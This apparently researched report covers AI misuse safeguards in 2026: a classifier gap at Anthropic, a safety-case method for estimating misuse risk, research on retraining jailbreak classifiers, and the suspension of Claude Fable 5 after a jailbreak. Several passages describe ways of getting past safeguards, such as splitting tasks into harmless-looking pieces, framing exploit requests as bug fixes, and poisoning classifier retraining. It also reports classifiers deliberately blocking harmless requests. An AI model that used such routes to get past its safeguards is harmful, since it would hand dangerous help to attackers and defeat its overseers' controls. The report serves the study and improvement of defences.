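Anthropic's ninety-minute response was fast, but it made little difference to the total exposure, which lasted two weeks. Had Anthropic taken a full day to respond, Mythos Preview would have been exposed for about 7% longer. Nearly all the exposure came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the problem, and it ended because somebody outside the company reported it. Published response times can therefore make a developer's incident handling look better than it is, unless the developer also publishes how long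 each incident went unnoticed.

Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi agreed that work on biological weapons was unlikely but worried more about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A model trained this way might gain some of Mythos Preview's dangerous abilities without any of its safeguards.

The press had reported something similar in April. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, described a worker at an Anthropic contractor who got into Mythos and shared the access with colleagues. The group reportedly asked the model only for simple things, such as building websites, to avoid attention. The month, the model and the involvement of contractors match, but the method described is different and the article mentions no stolen key, so these may be separate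 events.

### From "very low" to "low"

In its February assessment, Anthropic listed ways an attacker might get help from Claude and judged each unlikely. It now says it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The assessment therefore omitted a route used by 50,000 people, which added nothing to the risk estimate even though nobody had decided it was safe. Srivastava's rule against silently recording an unmeasured risk as zero is meant to prevent this, but it only helps if somebody knows the route exists.

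In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models had posed in February to low. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post mainly for security readers, called the change quiet and retroactive. Anthropic did publish the change and the failure behind it, but inside a 186-page document. Most news coverage led with a different rating, for the risk from misaligned models, which had also gone up to "low".

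The classifiers were running on the contractors' platforms again by the August assessment, which covers the period up to 15 July. Even so, Clubic reports that Anthropic now rates the risk "low but not negligible" rather than returning it to "very low". This is partly because the discovery of the gap pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

An example with invented numbers shows why fixing a fault can leave the estimated risk higher than before. Say a company has ten routes to its models. If its engineering is excellent, each route has a 1% chance of having a hidden gap. If its engineering is ordinary, the chance is 10%. The company thinks there is an 80% chance that its engineering is excellent and a 20% chance that it is ordinary. It then checks one route and finds a gap.

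| | Before the check | After finding one gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the engineering is ordinary | 20% | 71% |
| Chance of a gap on any other route | 2.8% | 7.4% |
| Expected gaps on the nine other routes | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The company repairs the gap it found, which makes that route safer. But it has learned that it is probably worse at avoiding gaps than it had believed, so the expected number of gaps on the other nine routes more than doubles. The only way to bring that estimate down again is to check those routes too.

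Other parts of the August report support the gloomier view. Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to keep certain transcripts of deceptive model behaviour out of its training data had been misconfigured for several model generations without anyone noticing. That failure did not involve weapons, but it was the same kind of mistake, because everyone believed the filters were working. thezvi was struck by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. He concluded from the biological gap that if someone claims to have got past the classifiers, there is a good chance they needed no jailbreak because they found a route where the classifiers were not running. Anthropic's bug bounty would not necessarily find such routes, since it pays people to defeat classifiers that are switched on.

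As thezvi noted, no strict definition seems to separate "very low" from "low" or "low" from "medium", so the change is hard to interpret. Still, outsiders now have one example of evidence that was enough to change the rating, which they did not have in February.

Anthropic's policy commits it to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, so the disclosure was partly an obligation. But the policy is voluntary, and a company could easily have decided that an embarrassing gap with no known victims was not noteworthy. Anthropic says it published these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. Constantin wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A developer that looks for and reports such failures will seem more dangerous than one that never looks, at least to anyone who compares only the ratings.

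### The dispute over the reworded threshold

While these problems were coming to light, Anthropic also changed a definition it uses to judge its models. Its policy treats known types of chemical and biological weapons separately from novel ones, which might be worse than any that exist. The classifier gap affected the rating for known weapons. The new definition, which took effect on 26 May 2026, concerns novel weapons.

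According to hugobowne's summary in *CB Threat Models*, a model crossed the old threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under Anthropic's new wording, the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for human expertise whose scarcity is currently an obstacle. The policy's example is a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes. The model crosses the threshold if such a team could use it to get from design to deployment without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, as it would otherwise have to.

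The new test is harder for a model to meet in the most important respect, because a model could help a team significantly, saving it months of work, without replacing the specialist. The test is stricter on Anthropic in other respects. It counts weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19, whereas the old wording required far worse. It also compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise each time a company releases a stronger model.

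According to Constantin, the August report states that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. On a plain reading of the old wording, they might well have met the previous one. Anthropic's policy would then have called for protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, and for work with policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early. It would not have forced Anthropic to withdraw a model.

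Anthropic said that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". That aim is reasonable, because "significantly help" is vague and, read literally, could cover a good search engine. But the policy's changelog contains no explanation beyond that one phrase, although it includes a full paragraph on why Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research in July.

thezvi accepted that replacing scarce experts is a sensible main scenario but objected to looking only at that one. His larger complaint was about commitments in general. He expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and he would prefer them to honour it even then, because a commitment made in advance is worth little if the company can redefine it when it becomes inconvenient. He conceded that companies must be able to relax rules when they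 have good evidence, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. Anthropic could have answered much of this by publishing an assessment of its models under both wordings on the day it made the change.

### No outside review, and some missing pages

Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to demand an outside review of any risk report. It had not used this power when the August report came out. Constantin put such a review first among the things that would settle doubts about the report, and thezvi thought the Trust should ask for one for the next report at the latest. Anthropic describes outside review as an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

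A review under these rules would carry some weight. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see everything except what the law requires the company to withhold, and they publish their opinion of both the report's reasoning and its redactions. Reviews can also change the text. After METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research, it issued an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

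It is less clear whether a review of the biology section in February would have found the missing classifiers. A reviewer can spot a weak step in an argument, but the contractors' platforms did not appear in the argument. Williams and Freund had noted that risk reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself, and in this case the company did not know the classifiers were missing. To find the gap, a reviewer would have needed a complete list of the ways people could reach the models, and permission to send test prompts through each one.

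Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review a draft of the section on misaligned models. The review, which Anthropic published, called the section candid and largely faithful. But it criticised Anthropic for removing from the public version every detail of an incident that the review ranked among the most informative about how the models behave. It argued that Anthropic could have published a summary without the sensitive parts. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but still left the incident out.

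That incident affects how much readers can infer from the failures Anthropic did disclose, even though it did not concern biological weapons. thezvi took the report as mildly good news, assuming those failures are typical of all the ones Anthropic knows about. He wrote that the conclusion would be different if Anthropic held back worse ones.

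## A proposal to recalculate misuse risk after deployment

Anthropic used judgement to move its rating from "very low" to "low". It had no formula for how much a missing classifier or a new jailbreak adds to the risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a formula for a hypothetical developer, with a routine for repeating the calculation for as long as a model is in use. Three of the paper's six authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's summary of the paper, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, presents the method as one possible way to connect safeguard tests with release decisions.

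A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The idea is older than AI, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. In the safety case of Clymer and colleagues, the developer aims to show that an AI assistant with safeguards adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm, measured, for example, in deaths or money lost per year. The developer argues that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route, and that this risk stays below that amount if the safeguards stay on and the developer follows its own procedures.

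The developer also has to show that the safeguards will stay on. For this, the paper relies on the developer's commitments and on a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. Neither would have revealed the setting that switched off Anthropic's classifiers on its contractors' platforms.

### Measuring the effort of an attack

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests covering what the novice would need to ask. They keep the set from the team that builds the safeguards so that the team can't tune the safeguards to it. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests. Each answer receives a score from 0 to 1, where 1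 means it is as helpful as the model's answer would be without safeguards. A curve for each red-teamer shows how many requests they had fulfilled over time. The developer combines these curves and extends them into a trend.

The conditions favour the red team. They can start with the easiest requests, learn their score after each submission, and use other AI models or jailbreaks bought on black markets. Contractors earn a bonus for raising the risk estimate, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. Contractors should own no shares in the developer, because shareholders would gain from a successful release. A real novice would need answers in the order the project required and often couldn't tell which were right. The measured effort should therefore be less than a novice would need, so the estimate should overstate the risk.

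Account bans need a separate test, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their score whenever it would have banned them. A second red team tries to get around the identity checks and open new accounts, to find out how much time to add. Experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team can't try.

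The developer also retrains its classifiers and the assistant every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has found. Once somebody has a universal jailbreak, further answers take almost no effort to get until the developer repairs the weakness. The proposal assumes that a novice can use only about three answers a day, so during the test weaknesses are repaired after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

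Frequent repair can multiply the work an attack takes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first with a publicly known method, and over seven hours to develop a new universal jailbreak for the second. Suppose a project needs 90 answers and each new jailbreak takes seven hours. If the developer never repairs anything, the attacker spends seven hours once. If each jailbreak yields only three answers before a repair, the attacker needs 30 jailbreaks, or 210 hours of expert work. AISI expects novices to take far longer than its experts. But it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a developer should plan for repairs.

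### From effort to expected harm

The next step is to ask how many attackers would put in that much effort. Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model, a more detailed version of the basic misuse formula of attempts, success and severity. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (a), the average damage from a success (D), how long attackers would be willing to persist, and their chance of success without the assistant. Tests of the assistant's capabilities give the chance of success with an unprotected version. The red team's results then show how far the safeguards delay an attacker:

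p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice makes per day, and E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards to get r answers. The chance of success is p_pre without safeguards and p_post with them. In words, a user facing safeguards reaches the same chance of success as an unprotected user, but E(r) days later. The expected harm per year is then:

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

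The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, so the integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. The developer does the same calculation for a world without the assistant and subtracts the result. What is left is the harm the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant contains the unprotected assistant's success curve, which appears to be a misprint.)

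An example with invented numbers shows how the safeguards reduce risk. Suppose attackers make 24 attempts a year, each needs 90 answers, which they get at a rate of three a day, and 40% of attackers who finish the work succeed. Suppose also that evading the safeguards adds 60 days.

| | Days of work needed | Attackers willing to spend that long | Success per attempt | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
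| No assistant | 120 | 1.25% | 0.5% | 0.12 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 20% | 4.8 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 2.5% | 1% | 0.24 |

The safeguards cut the expected successes from 4.8 to 0.24 a year because few attackers will work for 90 days. The safeguards don't make the project impossible for anyone. Half of the remaining 0.24 successes would have happened without the assistant, so the assistant adds 0.12 a year. The developer multiplies this by the average damage per success and compares the result with its threshold.

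The result depends heavily on the guess about how patient attackers are. If 5% of attackers would work for 90 days, rather than 2.5%, the expected number of successes doubles to 0.48 and the number added by the assistant triples to 0.36. Red-teaming can't determine which percentage is right, because it measures how hard the safeguards are to beat, not how long real attackers would keep trying.

### Why repair time matters

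The developer does this calculation before release and withholds the assistant if the risk is above the threshold. After release, the red team keeps working, often for months at a time, and watches for jailbreaks that other people post or sell. Each discovery can lower the measured effort and raise the estimated risk. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and recommend practising the response before release.

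To see whether a month would be fast enough for a repair, they simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly removed all protection. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to finish their projects. If the repair takes the full month, the developer has about two months to notice the problem, compared with the eleven months Anthropic took to notice its missing classifiers.

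A simpler calculation shows how the risk grows with the time a jailbreak stays open. As in the table, the developer faces two serious attempts a month, each with a 1% chance of success normally and a 20% chance while a jailbreak is open. Each attempt made while the jailbreak is open therefore adds 0.19 expected successes. A jailbreak open for three days coincides with 0.2 attempts on average and adds about 0.04 expected successes. One open for sixty days coincides with four attempts and adds about 0.76, more than the developer would otherwise expect in three years. The chance that at least one of those four attempts succeeds rises from about 4% to 59%.

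As with the contractors' API key, most of the exposure may come before the developer hears of the problem. If nobody notices for 57 days and the repair takes three, cutting the repair to one day lowers the added successes only from 0.76 to 0.73. Noticing after a week, with the same three-day repair, would lower them to 0.13. A developer in that position would gain much more from better detection than from faster retraining.

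This calculation treats each attempt as instantaneous. For a project lasting months, a three-day opening would supply only some of the answers, so 0.04 is probably too high unless the attacker had saved up questions for it. The simulation handles this better by letting each novice continue from the progress already made. Faster harms, such as malware that someone can write in an afternoon, may occur before any repair is possible. Clymer and colleagues accept that their method doesn't work well for such cases and leave them to future research.

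### Retraining safeguards on a few examples

A daily repair is useful only if a classifier can learn from very few examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024). They noted that attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release, and proposed that developers put more effort into spotting and quickly blocking new jailbreaks.

Researchers tested a defence against six known jailbreaking strategies on three language models, each with a classifier that checked what users typed. They gave the defence a few successful examples of each strategy, and a language model wrote up to 1,000 more in the same style. They then launched new attacks, some using familiar forms of the strategies and others using variants the defence had not seen, to imitate attackers who adapt.

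Retraining the classifier worked best of the five defences compared. With one real example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% on average, and of unfamiliar variants by 93.6%. The variants therefore kept 16 times as much of their original success rate as the familiar attacks did. Automatically written text filters also did well on familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect on the variants than retraining did.

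When the researchers retrained the classifier only on real examples, 12% of attacks succeeded across the familiar and unfamiliar sets. Adding the full number of artificial examples reduced this to about 1.3%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, so the classifier had mostly learned to recognise jailbreaks rather than to block more of everything.

Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, and used another AI model to do so. Their study shows how well a defence can learn from a jailbreak the developer has found, but not how long finding one takes. Real attackers also have more freedom to adapt than the experiment's prepared variants allowed. Peng and colleagues warned that rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can cause great damage. Developers do retrain classifiers, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

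Later research supports regular updating but shows its limits. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a standard classifier blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 12% to 50% of requests disguised by three methods absent from its training. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) followed a classifier through ten months of data from 2023, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. When they trained it only on the first month, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it weekly on new data that it had labelled itself cut the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%.

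This worked because the jailbreaks in the data changed slowly. On the last month of data, monthly retraining did as well as weekly, so the exact schedule mattered little for these jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues also tested two kinds of automated attack that did not appear in the data. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers, the weekly retrained classifier caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A separate monitor, which judged prompts by their effect on a model, caught 51% and 79%, including attacks that the classifier missed.

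*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards use the rapid response approach and that attackers can corrupt the retraining process. A developer that retrains its classifiers automatically every day therefore has to check their training data.

### What the estimate leaves uncertain

Real attackers may differ from the red team. Clymer and colleagues ask for red-teamers who are more skilled, on average, than individual novices. But when many people try to break a system, one unusually good attacker can publish a method that all the others use. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the red team search forums and black markets after release, so that it finds public jailbreaks as quickly as a novice would. This does little about jailbreaks that are kept private.

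The size of an attacker's budget also matters. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold. For the two strongest models, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. This is a good result, but it does not rule out a jailbreak within the budget of the novice in the safety case, who may have almost $30,000.

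Even the measure of effort is imprecise. Xander Davies, one of the paper's authors, mainly uses the time his team needs to break a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, he called this "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful requests, so a developer can't assume that a result for one kind of misuse applies to another. Davies also expects attackers to become more sophisticated, which is a good reason to repeat the tests after release.

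The number of attempts is harder to measure than the effort. The uplift model assumes a fixed number of independent attempts each year, and the simulation assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change that number. A widely shared jailbreak could easily attract more people. If it raised the rate from two attempts a month to ten, sixty days' exposure would produce about four expected successes, compared with 0.8 at the old rate. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error should overstate the risk. A conservative number of attempts would be high enough to allow for a surge.

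Successful but undetected misuse is less of a problem for this method than for a simple count of incidents, because a red-teamer who finds a weakness can raise the risk estimate before anyone has exploited it. But the method still requires estimates of how many people attempt misuse and how long they persist, and real incidents are among the few sources of evidence on both. The paper relies on experts for these estimates and gives no procedure for revising them from incident reports.

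Reports from outsiders could also shorten the time a jailbreak goes unnoticed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that independent researchers need effective ways to report jailbreaks to developers. It cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Repairing one of that many jailbreaks would not bring the chance of success from 20% back down to 1%, the drop assumed in the repair example. The developer would have to repair the weakness the jailbreaks share, or keep treating the model as exposed.

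The severity of a successful misuse attempt is often a guess too, and if that guess is ten times too low, the final risk estimate will be as well. The proposal calls for experts to choose pessimistic values, but warns that excessive pessimism could amount to "crying wolf" and burden developers unnecessarily. It describes its uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and argues that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

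That defence is stronger when a developer uses the model to compare options than when they use it in a safety case. The number of attempts and the damage from each success cancel out when two options are compared under the same conditions. In the invented example, safeguards cut the expected successes twentyfold whether there are 24 attempts a year or 2,400, and sixty days' exposure is twenty times as bad as three days'. So the model can help a developer decide which jailbreak to repair first, or whether to spend more on detection, even when nobody knows the total risk. A safety case needs more than a comparison because it has to show that the total added harm is below a threshold.

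Better evidence could replace some of the guesses. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should routinely measure uplift in studies with people, as Anthropic did in its planning trials. Such studies would improve the estimates of success with and without the assistant, but they can't show how many people will attempt an attack. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is not yet an agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. Two developers could therefore follow the same safety case, make different but defensible choices, and reach opposite decisions about release.

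## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much one jailbreak mattered, and the public lost access to Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June, warning that people would find ways past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to do so. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic, which had no reliable way to check users' nationality, switched it off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier.

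### The risk Anthropic accepted at launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and at first was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic announced Fable 5 as the version it had "made safe for general use".

The safeguards matter because the model is very good at breaking into software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published at launch, describes a test in which models try to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for known weaknesses in the Firefox browser. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, previously the strongest Claude model open to the public.

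On Fable 5, a probe reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. Opus 4.8 usually answers blocked requests instead. In one set of exploit-writing tests, these classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so the model may do part of a task before they stop it.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". But in its 12 June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer today, and that somebody will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Its strategy was to layer safeguards so that jailbreaks would be either narrow or very expensive, and to catch successful ones through monitoring.

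The tests before launch gave a fair idea of what attackers could achieve.

| Attacker | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks on Fable 5, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 |
| Public bug bounty, on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
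| Private bug bounty, on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| AISI, on Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours, later some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs, mostly on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | A working exploit for a Firefox flaw |

The bounty results make the safeguards look stronger than they are, because the hackers could not automate their attacks or go back a step after a block. The last two rows are more informative. Anthropic said on launch day that a skilled team with a few days could get some harmful help from the model despite these safeguards, so it had predicted the kind of bypass that Amazon's researchers achieved.

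Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to support its monitoring. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reported that the rule overrode earlier contracts under which Anthropic kept no traffic. According to CMOtech UK, the company wanted the data to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to reduce false positives. The outlet also reported that Anthropic said it would not train new models on the data.

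The missing classifiers on the contractors' platforms show the value of such records, since Anthropic could look for misuse there only because it still had the transcripts. They also show how short 30 days is, because if a jailbreak goes unnoticed for 60 days, half of the ordinary records of its use will be gone before anyone looks. Anthropic admitted that the rule caused real problems with customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that by September the company was introducing safeguards for businesses that it said could match the protection of zero retention while still letting it police misuse.

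### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, which makes it less likely that a harmful one will. The margin also reduces the harm from minor jailbreaks, because one that gets slightly past the classifier may only unlock something Anthropic would have allowed if it could reliably tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

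For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It knew that this would frustrate users but preferred it to withholding the model's other abilities. In early July Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should do with four kinds of request:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits | Block |
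| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging and installing security fixes | Allow, though some blocks occur by mistake |

A wide margin makes the number of jailbreaks a poor measure of danger, because more jailbreaks will unlock nothing harmful. But it also makes it easy for a developer to dismiss an embarrassing bypass. Anthropic could have made its case in June more convincing by publishing this detailed list at launch, before there was a particular jailbreak to argue about.

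### The order and its withdrawal

The think tank CNAS wrote in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that within days of Fable 5's release, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. CNAS says the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

The department used export controls, which normally restrict the flow of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. Its order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. CNAS says the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress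 in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the export controls on both models. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence to export the models. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks.

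### How serious the bypass was

The government's supporters and critics gave very different accounts of what happened. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. According to CNAS, the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic said that the order contained no specific details and that officials had offered it only verbal evidence. Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Claude, has said little in public. Its spokesperson told Fox Business that governments often consult the company on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

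On 12 June, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, already known flaws. On 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

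Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, largely agreed with Anthropic in an account on the blog of the software developer Willison (2026). Anthropic had shown her the report, and she said it was not paying her. She thought the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that no one could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Schneier (2026) was more critical in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. He called Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of Anthropic's more powerful model and noted how quickly people had got past its restrictions. Separately, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after launch, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

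Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence that the technique would give them nothing new on harder tasks, because Amazon's researchers may have tried it only on easy flaws. Running the same technique on tasks that Opus 4.8 usually fails, such as the Firefox exploits, would test this. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but it did not publish results from such a test.

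Its description of the bypass as a borderline case also fits the flaw-finding better than the exploit, because its own list puts exploit development in the high-risk category, which Fable 5 is supposed to block. So the safeguards failed at something they were meant to do, even if the result was trivial.

Anthropic's broader objection was that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. Good evidence supports this. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reported that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the team's testing short, so 11 is a minimum. But the order left the two older models on sale. CNAS notes that in April AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, and that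 had led to no export controls either.

The government could reply that a jailbreak matters more on a stronger model. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 writes a working Firefox exploit 8.8% of the time, while Fable 5 does so 88.4% of the time. That would be a good reason to treat Fable 5 more strictly if the bypass unlocked those abilities. The public evidence suggests it didn't, but the government may have had evidence it has not released.

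Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. CNAS, which took no side on how serious the jailbreak was, proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, and the National Security Agency set up a standing process for reported jailbreaks. The two agencies would reproduce each one and test it on models from across the industry before officials chose a response. This would have helped in June, because the main factual dispute was about what the technique could do and which other models could do the same.

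### The repair and what it cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier against the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that what occasionally gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The lack of detail matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 69 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts would also give the monitoring more chances to detect them.

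The 99% figure applies to a known technique, so it does not measure protection against new ones. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if Anthropic's report is accurate, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards whose failure had led another part to act. Unlike the jailbreaks in the earlier repair-time calculation, this one added no exposure while Anthropic built the fix, because nobody outside the company could use Fable 5.

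Anthropic admitted that the new classifier more often flagged legitimate users' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it did not say how much more often. Moussouris had warned of roughly this problem.

Anthropic later reversed part of the restriction. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, states that the new model lets all users search source code for flaws. Less than three months after the order, any user could therefore ask for most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get. The model still blocks searches of compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches customers, because attackers are more likely to need those searches. Anthropic also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had produced at launch.

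Outside testers attacked Fable 5.1 before its release. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on it and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into pieces that each looked harmless, and in four of them they produced an exploit with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well on their own, but reports no test of this. In a separate automated attack, the security company Gray Swan asked for harmful or dual-use information 200 times and got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions.

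Anthropic also wrote in September that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover and easy to use on a model that gives attackers a lot of extra help. The statement therefore might not cover a universal jailbreak that took an expert months to find.

### Loosening the biology filters

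Feedback from users also led Anthropic to relax a safeguard. It had launched Fable 5 with a block on almost all biology questions because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic said it would otherwise have had to delay the release by weeks or months to build a more precise classifier. While the block was in place, people with ordinary questions about symptoms or laboratory results got answers from a weaker model.

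On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that had cut these switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden content to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 still switches to the weaker model for questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their research.

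The 85% figure measures the relief for users, not how much protection Anthropic gave up. The company says it verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no rate. If the old filter missed one harmful request in 1,000 and the new one missed one in 100, ten times as many harmful requests would get through, but the figure could still be 85%.

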